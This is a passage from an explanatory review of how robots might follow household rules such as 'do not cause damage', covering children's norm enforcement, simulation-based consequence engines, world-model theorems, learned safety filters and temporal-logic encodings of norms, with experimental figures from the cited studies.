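If children enforce rules before they can answer such questions, enforcing a rule cannot always require explicit counterfactual reasoning. But young children may enforce only simple rules. The puppet's mistake, for example, was the wrong kind of act, like entering the study, so a child could recognise it without considering its effects. If so, the order of development would show that recognising wrong acts comes first, but not that it is enough to enforce "do not cause damage".

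Levine and colleagues partly tested the reply with 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one of their stories, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that children use to walk home. In one version, he is the only child who wants a rock. In the other, all the children want one but have decided to leave the path intact. Taking one rock does no harm in either version, and the children in the study knew that nobody else would take one.

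On the first story they heard, the children were more likely to approve when Jimmy was the only one interested, and the researchers found no significant change with age. However, of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the direction that universalisation predicts, and 11 changed in the opposite direction. The children's experiment also had no version in which taking every rock would be harmless, so some children may have objected just because others in the story were holding back, which they could recognise without imagining the path gone.

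This test doesn't refute the reply, though the reply may be based on too low an estimate of what young children can do. A better test would be to ask children whether someone broke a rule against causing damage when the damage would have happened anyway, and then ask the same children what would have happened if that person had not acted.

### Norms that come with a place

Adults seem to recall many norms as soon as they recognise where they are. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to list either what people are supposed to do there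 or what they are not allowed to do.

The researchers then compared the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second study, 100 people decided whether a given norm applied to a picture. Almost all of them recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the pictured place, and they rejected those from other places about half the time. Prohibitions distinguished the places less sharply, and people took longer to recognise them.

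Malle and colleagues point out that a single prescription can specify what a robot should do, whereas a prohibition rules something out without suggesting an alternative. All three of the household's rules are prohibitions. Knowing that it is in a hallway will therefore help the robot less with "do not cause damage" than with a prescription such as "wipe your wheels at the door".

The participants answered quickly, which suggests that people retrieve such norms from memory. But they were naming and recognising kinds of action, such as talking in a library. They did not have to decide whether a particular noise would disturb a particular reader, so the experiments cannot show how people handle rules about results.

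### From people to robots

If people can apply a rule without counterfactuals, that shows it is possible only for something with a person's other abilities. An adult who immediately sees that a vase is too close to the edge may be drawing on years of watching things fall. A robot without that experience might need to simulate the fall. Conversely, a robot might not need a simulation that people do use. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, argue that robots should not copy human cognition just to be similar to it.

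Their own proposal uses analogy. A kitchen robot is about to bring a knife to a woman whose back is turned, and it compares the situation with three stored stories. The closest, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is about an attacker with a baseball bat, so the robot changes its plan to warn her first. The new plan is closest to a story about a cook who calls out while carrying a hot saucepan, so the robot goes ahead. No step requires it to predict an injury. But in the first comparison, the second-closest story, with a score of 0.4285, was about surprising someone with flowers. If the scores had been slightly different, the robot would have approached her with the knife without warning her.

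Evidence about human judgment is more useful for deciding which answers a robot should give than how it should compute them. If the people it serves call something "damage caused by the robot" only when the damage would not have happened anyway, the robot's judgments must also depend on whether it would have. The robot could use a structural causal model or a shortcut that gives the same answers in that house, though the shortcut may fail in another house, as the adjusted score for wedges and brackets did.

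A robot can also match people's verdicts only when people agree, and they often don't. Awad and colleagues say they studied what people think is right, not what is right. Opinion on the guide dog was split 48% to 52%, so a robot at the restaurant door could predict human judgment perfectly and still have to ask the owner whether to let the dog in.

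## What happened when robots simulated consequences before acting?

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out actions there and prepare for dangers before they arose. Germund Hesslow later proposed the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking is simulated interaction with the world. In this theory, a person who thinks about pushing a vase off a table uses the same brain processes as in a real push, but without moving, and the brain supplies the sights and sounds that would follow. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) names both ideas as forerunners of robots that carry a simulator of themselves and their surroundings.

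These robots show how far a machine can follow a rule such as "do no harm" by predicting the effects of its actions. They do not test the simulation theory of cognition. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) designed their simulator around what the robot's task required because, as they point out in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, cognitive scientists have not worked out how the brain runs such simulations.

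### The consequence engine

The robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) has an internal simulator called a consequence engine. The simulator starts from the current positions of the robot and everyone nearby, and simulates what would happen to all of them for each action the robot could take next. A second program scores the danger to each of them. A rule then selects among the scored actions and sends the result to the robot's ordinary controller.

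In one example, a robot and a woman are both heading towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

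If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Her danger scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into her. If she were nowhere near the hole and all her scores were 0, the robot would turn left or stand still.

The engine scores standing still like any other action, so it can enforce Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction. But the rule also gives the human absolute priority, so the robot would drive into the hole to reduce her danger from 1 to 0.

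### One rescue or two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena about two metres across. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square, and a second e-puck, which could not detect the hole, played the human. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second it could simulate about 30 possible actions for ten seconds each.

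On its own, the robot always steered round the hole to reach its goal. When a second robot headed for the hole, the first left its route and drove into the second robot's path. This triggered the second robot's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole. The rescue worked in every run.

The researchers then added a third e-puck, so that two stand-ins for humans approached the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that the robot had time to save one, but it would start towards one stand-in, detect the danger to the other and change course, until it was too late for both. It did better when small differences in timing or position let it detect one danger first.

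The engine recalculated everything twice a second and kept no memory of its last choice, so the robot could abandon a rescue it had begun. Yet each simulated rescue assumed that the robot would finish it, and in the failed runs this prediction of the robot's own behaviour was wrong. A rule for choosing between the two rescues could have prevented this, but the team left one out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it.

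### What the designers supplied by hand

Winfield and colleagues told the robot where the hole was, and an overhead tracking system gave it every robot's position. They also supplied its model of the other robots, which assumed that each would continue in a straight line at its current speed. The robot did not face the frame problem because the designers had chosen the few things worth simulating.

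The researchers also chose the numbers that stood for harm. They gave falling into the hole the highest danger score, so the robot never had to interpret the word "harm". A home robot with the same engine might predict how loud a dragged box will be at the bedroom door, but somebody would still have to decide how much noise counts as disturbing.

Vanderelst and Winfield replaced the fixed scores with a formula when they moved the engine to NAO robots, which are small humanoids:

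safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, between the robot playing the human and a table the researchers had designated as dangerous. Safety is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield say they picked the values 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily, and that other values gave similar results.

The robot judged each action only by the human's safety unless the action left that safety score above 0.75, in which case the robot also considered its own safety and its orders. By the formula, a score of 0.75 corresponds to about 36 centimetres, so "do not let a human come to harm" effectively meant "keep the other robot at least 36 centimetres from that table".

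With this rule, the robot avoided the dangerous table when nobody was at risk, but went there when ordered to. When the other robot walked towards danger, the first robot stepped in its way. It did this even when it had orders to go elsewhere, and carried out those orders afterwards.

The humanoid also used the direction of the other robot's gaze to guess where that robot was going, and it considered at most five options at a time. The program enforced an option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, to prevent needless switching. None of the four experiments put two robots in danger at once, so they did not test whether this margin would stop the dithering.

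### Prediction against reflexes

Blum and colleagues compared an e-puck robot that used a consequence engine with one that relied on reflexes. Each had to travel along a corridor one metre wide, where five other robots were moving, without coming within 22 centimetres of any of them. In 54 runs with each controller, the robot that relied on reflexes was too close to another robot for 25.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the robot with the engine. Keeping its distance made the journey of the robot with the engine 61% slower and 37% longer.

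The robot with the engine had better information as well as better prediction. It knew every robot's position from an overhead tracking system. The robot with reflexes used infrared sensors that reached only a few centimetres, so it could not detect most violations of the 22-centimetre limit. With the same tracking data, a robot that simply turned away from anything within 30 centimetres might have done much better than the robot with reflexes did.

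The engine looked between 7.5 and 15 seconds ahead. Blum and colleagues warn that looking much further would paralyse the robot, because almost any action eventually leads to a dangerous encounter. They suggest giving less weight to distant dangers. They also expect trouble if two robots with engines meet, because each would simulate the other as moving straight ahead. Both might then dodge from side to side, like two pedestrians meeting on a pavement.

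### Proving what the engine will choose

Experiments cover only the situations that somebody sets up, whereas model checking uses one program to examine every possible run of another. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that they could check it this way. They simulated a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

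Dennis and colleagues used the checker to prove that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because although the first human is always safe, the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move is always to a far corner, which leaves the hole between it and the second human. The researchers proved the weaker guarantee that a human never falls in if the robot believes she is in danger and believes it has a safe path to her.

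They then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only if all four actions did.

This proves that the engine ranks predicted outcomes in the order its designers intended. The proof would hold even if every prediction were wrong, so it does not show that anyone is safe. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine depends on its simulator, that people must set its priorities, and that it rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. The last would be a serious limitation for "do not disturb anyone", since the noise that wakes a sleeper may go unnoticed at a party.

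The engine also evaluates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless step will leave the robot with only harmful options. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) makes a similar criticism of consequence engines in general, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a robot's behaviour departs from what is acceptable.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe what they say is the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. It replaces a single score with logical rules in order of priority, which are easier for people to inspect and for a model checker to handle. If none of the controller's options keeps the person far enough from danger, a planner adds new ones, such as places where the robot could intercept the person.

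This robot assumes that the human is walking in a straight line towards some object and that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. In a real kitchen, it might therefore correctly predict the path of somebody going to turn off a hot stove, but misunderstand why she was going there and block her way.

### Simulating what a person intends

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, built a robot that considers several intentions a person might have. In their main scenario, a person is about to cross a room to a couch, and a ball lies on the floor between them. The robot treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination and simulates the person's walk to it using a copy of its own navigation software.

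The robot can't tell how far down the person is looking, so it repeats the simulation for a range of gaze angles. If the person doesn't see the ball at some angle, the simulated path may run into it. The robot then simulates the same walk, with the same destination and gaze, but with itself standing somewhere else in the room. If the person would notice the robot there and avoid the ball by walking around the robot, the robot moves to that spot.

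Here the robot compares staying put with moving, and keeps the person's hidden gaze the same in both simulations. It looks for a way to prevent the collision at every gaze angle that seems risky, so it doesn't need to infer the true angle, as it might after an accident.

The researchers ran the scenario 180 times in simulation and discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the other 167, it missed no dangers but raised false alarms about 20% of the time. Roughly four in ten of its warnings were false (a precision of 0.61). Zapata and colleagues blame the false alarms on noisy distance measurements and inaccurate shapes in the simulator. When the robot predicted a collision, it found a preventive action 85% of the time, in about three-quarters of a second on average.

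In a second test, six people used a joystick to steer the simulated person from a view that hid the ball, and all of them avoided the ball once the robot came into view. In a third, five people crossed a real room while reading and were told to ignore a backpack on the floor. The robot moved next to the backpack every time, and nobody tripped.

However, some of these people were startled. The simulator counted only collisions as harm, so the robot could not take their surprise into account. A household with the rule "do not disturb anyone" might care about people being startled, especially if four in ten of the robot's interventions are unnecessary.

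### Trying out each meaning of a command

None of these robots had to interpret unclear words. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) studies robots that receive ambiguous commands. If someone tells a typical robot to punch "the student" when two students are in the room, it immediately asks which one. Asking suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even if it would refuse once it had an answer. In earlier studies, people who watched such exchanges became more likely to think the robot would consider the act permissible, and more likely to consider it permissible themselves.

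Jackson and Williams's robot evaluates every possible meaning of a command before it replies. For each one, it makes a temporary copy of its stored information about the world and looks for a way to carry out the command in that copy. It rejects a meaning if the action is impossible or would involve a forbidden action or state. If no meanings remain, the robot explains why it can't comply. If one remains, it announces that it is assuming that meaning and goes ahead. If several remain, it asks the person to choose from only those.

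In a simulated demonstration, a robot had two notebooks, two vases and a mug in front of it. When told to get the notebook, it asked whether the person meant the red one or the green one. When told to destroy the notebook, it refused to destroy either one. When told to get the vase, it fetched the plastic one because its designers had forbidden it to pick up the fragile one.

The robot's simulation works through each action's listed requirements and effects, without any physics, and assumes that every permitted action succeeds. It does not predict that the fragile vase will break; the designers made that prediction themselves when they put the vase on the forbidden list.

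To test how people react, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 online participants one of two videos. In both, a person alone in an office tells a humanoid robot to steal "the cash box", although there are two cash boxes. In one video, the robot asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden.

Participants who saw the refusal rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They were also less likely to think that stealing the box would be permissible, or that the robot believed it would be. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors of 18.7 for participants' own view of the theft and about 12,900 for their view of what the robot believed. A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor the predicted difference over no difference, not how large the difference is.

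The first video ended before the robot could refuse, and Jackson and Williams accept that showing the refusal might have narrowed the gap. The command also contained the forbidden word. If the person had said "fetch me the cash box", a ban on stealing would have stopped the robot only if it could work out that fetching the box was theft. The method resolves uncertainty about which object someone means, but not about what counts as stealing.

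A robot with a consequence engine, which simulates the results of actions before the robot acts, could handle an unclear rule by checking each predicted result against several readings of the rule. Suppose a household's rule is "do not disturb anyone", and the robot considers three possible noise limits at the bedroom door of 30, 40 and 50 decibels. If it predicts that dragging a box will make 55 decibels of noise there, dragging would break the rule under all three limits, and the robot can refuse without asking. If it predicts 35 decibels for carrying the box, carrying would break the rule only under the strictest limit, so the robot has a reason to ask.

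If the robot simulated the consequences of each reading of a rule, it would need to ask the household far fewer questions about vague words. This would help less with open texture, because the robot can only simulate readings that somebody has already thought of.

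## Do capable robots have world models good enough to foresee violations?

The robots with consequence engines could look ahead because engineers had written simulators for them. Many newer robots have no built-in simulator and learn from recordings of successful movements instead. They can become very good at their tasks, but it is less clear that they also learn enough about the world to foresee that they are about to break a rule.

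Rodney Brooks, who built robots without detailed internal descriptions of the world, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot can behave intelligently just by sensing and reacting in a continuous loop. That may be enough for carrying boxes, but a robot that has to observe the effects of an action can't know beforehand that the action will break a vase.

### A theorem about capable agents

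*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. The agent receives a goal, such as "go to the charger, then to the kitchen", and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The theorem covers any agent whose chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

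The theorem assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the agent observes the current state completely, and that the chances of moving from one state to another never change. The agent must have at least two actions, and it must be able to get from every state to every other. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Someone who knows only what the agent does when given various goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of that probability, and the error is at most

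|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To get the estimate, the observer gives the agent goals of the form "achieve this or that", where it cannot achieve both. A competent agent pursues the option more likely to succeed, so each choice gives information about the probabilities. The bound on the error shrinks as the goals get longer. If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, its bound is only about 1.4 times as large.

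By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next state can be perfect at every goal it pursues without its behaviour revealing any of the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. So a robot that reacts well from moment to moment, as Brooks recommended, may have no world model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but they do not prove that the agent uses it to plan. A robot might encode the chance that a box will hit the table and never use it to choose its actions. The recovered model also consists only of predictions, so even a perfect one would not be enough to answer counterfactual questions.

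### Rare and irreversible damage

Suppose a robot never does worse than the best possible agent on any goal up to depth 101, so n − 1 is 100 and δ is 0. If an event has probability 0.5, an observer can estimate that probability to within √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. For an event of probability 0.01, the error bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would still be consistent with the theorem.

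That gap is serious because a decent household robot rarely breaks things. If dragging a box past the table breaks a vase 1% of the time, and the robot does it every evening, the household loses three or four vases a year. To guarantee an estimate between 0.5% and 1.5%, the observer would need a robot that handles goals with nearly 800 sub-goals.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent meets the theorem's condition for long goals. They prove that an agent with no memory of past states, if it is even slightly suboptimal, will fall below any given success standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore ask what an observer can conclude from an agent's competence at goals that concern one particular event.

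Their method works by repetition. Suppose the robot lifts a box nine times and the box sometimes slips. The observer asks for either exactly two slips or exactly three, then for either three or four, and so on, and the robot's first action reveals its choice. If it prefers three to two and also prefers three to four, the chance of a slip must lie between 3/10 and 4/10, so the estimate is 0.35. With more lifts the intervals become narrower, and the error is at most

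|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for failure rates below one half. For goals of depth 101 and no failures, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Probability of the event | Largest error, Richens and colleagues | Largest error, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The newer bound is much better for common events and useful for an event of probability 0.01, but at 0.001 both bounds are more than four times the probability. The procedure also needs the true probability as an input, because it certifies the robot's knowledge by checking that this value falls within the calculated range. To use the procedure, a household would already have to know how often dragging breaks vases, and it could then give the robot that figure directly.

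Both papers assume that the agent can always get back to where it started. That holds in the lifting example, where the robot can pick the box up and try again after a slip, but it fails once a vase has shattered. The theorems therefore do not show that a capable robot knows about irreversible damage, which is the kind the household most wants to prevent.

### How robots use learned world models

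Designers can train a world model separately instead of relying on hidden knowledge. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as camera images, from models that predict a latent state. A latent state is a list of numbers that summarizes what the robot has observed. One neural network, the encoder, computes this list from the camera image, and a second predicts how an action will change it. Many latent models also have a third network that scores the predicted state.

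Video models can depict things that ordinary physics simulators handle badly, such as a cloth crumpling in a gripper. But *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that objects in the generated videos sometimes appear, vanish or change shape. If the vase vanishes from a generated video, the robot cannot tell whether dragging the box would have broken it.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes two ways to use a world model while the robot is working. In the first, the robot's controller proposes several actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the robot takes the action with the best score. In the second, the controller proposes a single action, and a safety filter replaces it if the predicted outcome looks dangerous.

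*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that searching many options for the best one can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the robot considers 20 plans that would all break the vase, and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting that each one is safe. The chance that at least one plan looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single plan. If any plan looks safe, the robot will choose it and break the vase.

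### Models that expect success

In practice the errors are not independent, and they are biased towards predicting success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip, letting go early or tilting the wrist, and checked whether world models predicted the failure. Across 12 model configurations, they found a pervasive "optimism bias", a tendency to show the task succeeding anyway. Larger models did not reliably follow the given actions any better. They suspect the cause is the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model can do well on such data by learning that a cup usually gets lifted when a hand is near it, whatever the hand does.

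Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the problem on simulated tasks. They altered successful runs partway through and replayed them from the same start to see which altered runs failed. The model they tested, Cosmos Policy, controls a robot and also predicts a value between 0 and 1 for how well the task will go. It gave 79% of 484 failures a value above 0.5. Given one success and one failure at random, it ranked the success higher about half the time, no better than chance. Yet the same model completed 98.4% of the tasks when it controlled the robot.

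This result does not contradict the theorem, which applies to agents that are competent at a much wider range of goals. A robot that can reliably put a cup on a shelf may not be able to drop the cup exactly three times on request. Robots mostly learn a limited set of tasks, so their success rates are poor evidence that they can foresee failures.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on the altered runs, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. The share of failed runs with a value above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained versions. In the version they tested most fully, the model ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time. For a physical arm moving a cup, the share of failed runs whose predictions looked more like success than failure fell from 90% to 33%.

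With equal numbers of failures, training on altered versions of successful runs produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for training on the robot's own failures. An altered run has the same start as a success and differs only in the action, so it isolates the action's effect.

The repair also made the model wrongly mark more successful runs as failures (38%, up from 31%). On a separate group of tasks that the new training data did not cover, the model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave a low value to 99% of successes, so a robot that relied on those values would refuse almost everything.

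A robot can fail even when it accurately predicts the outcome. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a network that generates both a robot's actions and a video of what will follow. In a review of 20 failures in uncluttered scenes, the video had correctly shown the outcome in 19, such as a block that the gripper never released. The robot went ahead anyway because nothing checked the video against the goal. When the researchers varied the scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene, and preventing those requires better predictions.

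### Safety filters

A latent safety filter supplies such a check. Its designers first train a classifier on states that somebody has labelled safe or failed, which gives each latent state a margin l that is negative in failure states. They then use the world model to calculate a safety value for each state z:

V(z) = max over policies of the lowest margin l reached from z onwards

If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. When the controller proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state and lets the action through if V stays above a threshold. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, for example by braking. The filter enforces whatever the labels describe, so a filter for "do not disturb anyone" would need labeled examples of disturbance.

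A filter can't react to something the encoder has left out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrated this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. The camera image showed a block in the way, in a different place each time. They built 600 pairs of scenes in which the ball, the goal and the proposed push were identical, but the block's position made the push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter working from the world model's latent state gave both scenes the same verdict in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, and it could do that without recording the block.

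The filter nevertheless met its statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues wanted it to accept at most 2% of dangerous pushes, so they scored 598 known dangerous pushes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. In the test, it accepted 1.8% of all dangerous pushes but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. Most dangers in the maze came from the walls, which the filter handled well, so the overall rate was low despite the higher rate for the block. A household robot's filter could likewise pass such a test and still let the robot break a vase. The filter in the study also refused 30% of safe pushes.

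Adding safety labels to the world model's own training changed little. A separate encoder trained only on those labels did much better. Its filter told the two scenes apart in 86% of the pairs, accepted 3% of the block dangers and refused 16% of safe pushes. With this filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals it could reach, as many as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended against a wall fell from 37% to 6%. But an encoder trained on one rule's labels may not keep the information another rule depends on, such as whether a bedroom door is closed when the encoder was trained only to avoid blocks.

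A filter can also fail because the world has changed since training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. Some filters try to detect such errors by checking whether several trained networks make different predictions. Here the predictions still agreed, and the car crashed. In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. A standard filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

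Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted state with the state shown in the next camera image. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states, and it judges the action by the worst of them. In 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, this filter did particularly well when the camera images arrived late, rescuing twice as many failing throws as the best rival filter.

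This makes the filter cautious once its predictions have started to go wrong. It helps less when the damage is the first sign of trouble. If a table leg is loose, the predictions may be accurate until the box touches the table. The vase filter also learned from 1,286 simulated failures, too many to collect in a real household.

### Comparing actions under the same conditions

A filter checks whether an action will end badly. To follow "do not cause damage", the robot may also need to determine whether things would have ended badly without the action. *WhatIf* proposes a world model for manipulation that addresses this second question.

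The model infers properties such as mass and friction from what the robot has observed. For each action the robot might take, it predicts which objects will touch and how strongly they will affect each other. It then predicts the outcome of every action using the same physical properties and the same chance disturbances. For example, if an arm has pushed a red block into a blue one, the model can remove the collision, keep the properties and disturbances fixed, and predict what would have happened if the arm had gripped the red block instead. Any object that neither action would affect keeps its actual outcome.

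Before switching from its current plan ā to a new plan a, the robot calculates the probability of harm:

P(harm) = P( J(ξ, a) − J(ξ, ā) < −δ )

Here ξ is the physical situation, J is the total reward a plan would earn in it, and δ is now the largest loss the designer is willing to ignore. Among the plans whose probability of harm is below a set limit, the robot switches to the one with the best average improvement after a deduction for uncertainty.

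As with the sleepers in the two households, ordinary predictions cannot determine this probability. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, two plans have rewards that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one possible world, hidden conditions affect both plans equally, so they always earn the same. In another, hidden conditions affect them in opposite ways, so if one plan earns 0.7, the other would have earned −0.7. Records of the two plans look the same in both worlds. But if harm means losing more than one point by switching plans, its probability is 0 in the first world and 31% in the second. A robot that simulated the plans with separate random draws would calculate 24% in both.

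*WhatIf* gets a definite answer by assuming that the action matters only through the contacts it creates and that everything else stays the same. To encourage this structure during training, the designers have the model imagine an alternative outcome, infer the situation from it, and check that it recovers the original outcome. But a model of either world would pass this test, because in the second world 0.7 becomes −0.7 and then 0.7 again. Designers can find out which world they are in by rerunning the same situation in a simulator, but in a real house the answer depends on whether the assumed structure is right.

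The predictions also depend on complete records. If the robot's operator during training could see when the table leg was loose, and carried the boxes on those evenings instead of dragging them, recordings that omit the loose leg will make dragging look safer than it is.

Even when the probability of harm is correct, it measures harm relative to the robot's current plan, so continuing that plan always counts as harmless. If the plan involves dragging a box into the table, this constraint gives the robot no reason to stop, although the reward might. To enforce "do not cause damage", a household would have to measure harm against a different baseline, such as waiting.

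Whatever the baseline, simulating two plans under the same conditions removes most of the noise from the comparison when luck affects both in nearly the same way. If their rewards have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the robot needs only a tenth as many simulations to rank them just as reliably. After a failure, the robot can also use the model to search for an action that would have done better in the same situation, and if it finds none, the failure was unavoidable.

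All of this is still a design. The paper proposes experiments that would compare the design's counterfactual predictions with restarted simulations, but it reports no results.

### Counterfactual questions about videos

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) poses a simpler kind of "what if" question to language models that interpret video. Its benchmark, Causal-Plan-Bench, uses videos of everyday and factory work, mostly filmed from the worker's point of view. Of the 1,200 questions, 100 show a step and ask what would directly follow if a key condition did not hold. For example, a question might show someone rinsing out a jar and ask what would happen if the lid were still on.

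GPT-6 Astra scored 46.3 out of 100 on these questions, and the other general-purpose models scored between 31.5 and 37.9. Causal Planner, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on a million questions and answers about cause and effect, scored 46.5, up from 33.4 before training. Experts scored 86.5 on a group of tasks that also includes repairing faulty plans and recovering from failures, but they belonged to the team that developed the tasks, so outsiders might score lower. Another language model graded the answers and gave scores about three points higher than human graders did.

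These scores suggest that current models would often misjudge the consequences when something is wrong, such as a box having a wet bottom. The benchmark did not involve robots, so it is unknown how much a better score would reduce accidents. Its counterfactual questions also state which condition has changed, so they do not test whether a model can infer hidden conditions from an outcome.

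## How is a written rule turned into limits on a robot's motion?

Even a perfect world model could predict only that dragging a box will take the robot's elbow ten centimetres past the study door, not whether that breaks the rule "stay out of the study". Somebody has to translate the rule into conditions that a planner can check against predicted states. Engineers mostly do this with temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time, and deontic logic, which describes what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. "Defeasible" versions of deontic logic also allow for exceptions.

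### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the study". It adds operators for time, including G (always, from now on), F (at some later time) and U (until). "Stay out of the study" becomes

G ¬in_study

which means that the robot is not in the study at any step. "If you open the study door, close it again" becomes G(opened → F closed). "Do not vacuum until she wakes" becomes ¬vacuuming U awake. Taken strictly, this last formula also requires her to wake at some point, which the household never asked for.

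A planner cannot check the door rule from the present alone, because whether the robot still has a door to close depends on what it did earlier. Software therefore converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state is updated at each step to record the parts of the robot's history that matter to the rule. The automaton for the door rule needs two states, "nothing to do" and "door to close". The planner then treats being in the kitchen as two different situations, depending on whether the robot has a door to close.

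*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the standard planning problem, in which the designer divides the robot's space into regions and lists which statements are true in each. "In_study" names a region that the designer has already drawn, so the formula does not determine where the study is.

The formula also does not distinguish between small and large violations. Once the robot has put a wheel in the study, G ¬in_study is false and stays false whatever happens next. A planner that only maximises its chance of satisfying the formula therefore rates leaving at once the same as staying all evening.

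*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) solved this by letting the robot suspend a norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, as if that step had not happened, and adds the norm's weight to the plan's total penalty. Later penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If "stay out of the study" has a weight of 10, one step in the study adds 10 and three steps add 10 + 9.9 + 9.8 = 29.7, so leaving sooner keeps the penalty lower.

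The test of the method used a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and do not injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000). In one scenario, the robot finds broken glass and vacuums it up because leaving it would carry a larger penalty. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Leaving it for even one step would carry an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that a person will walk in.

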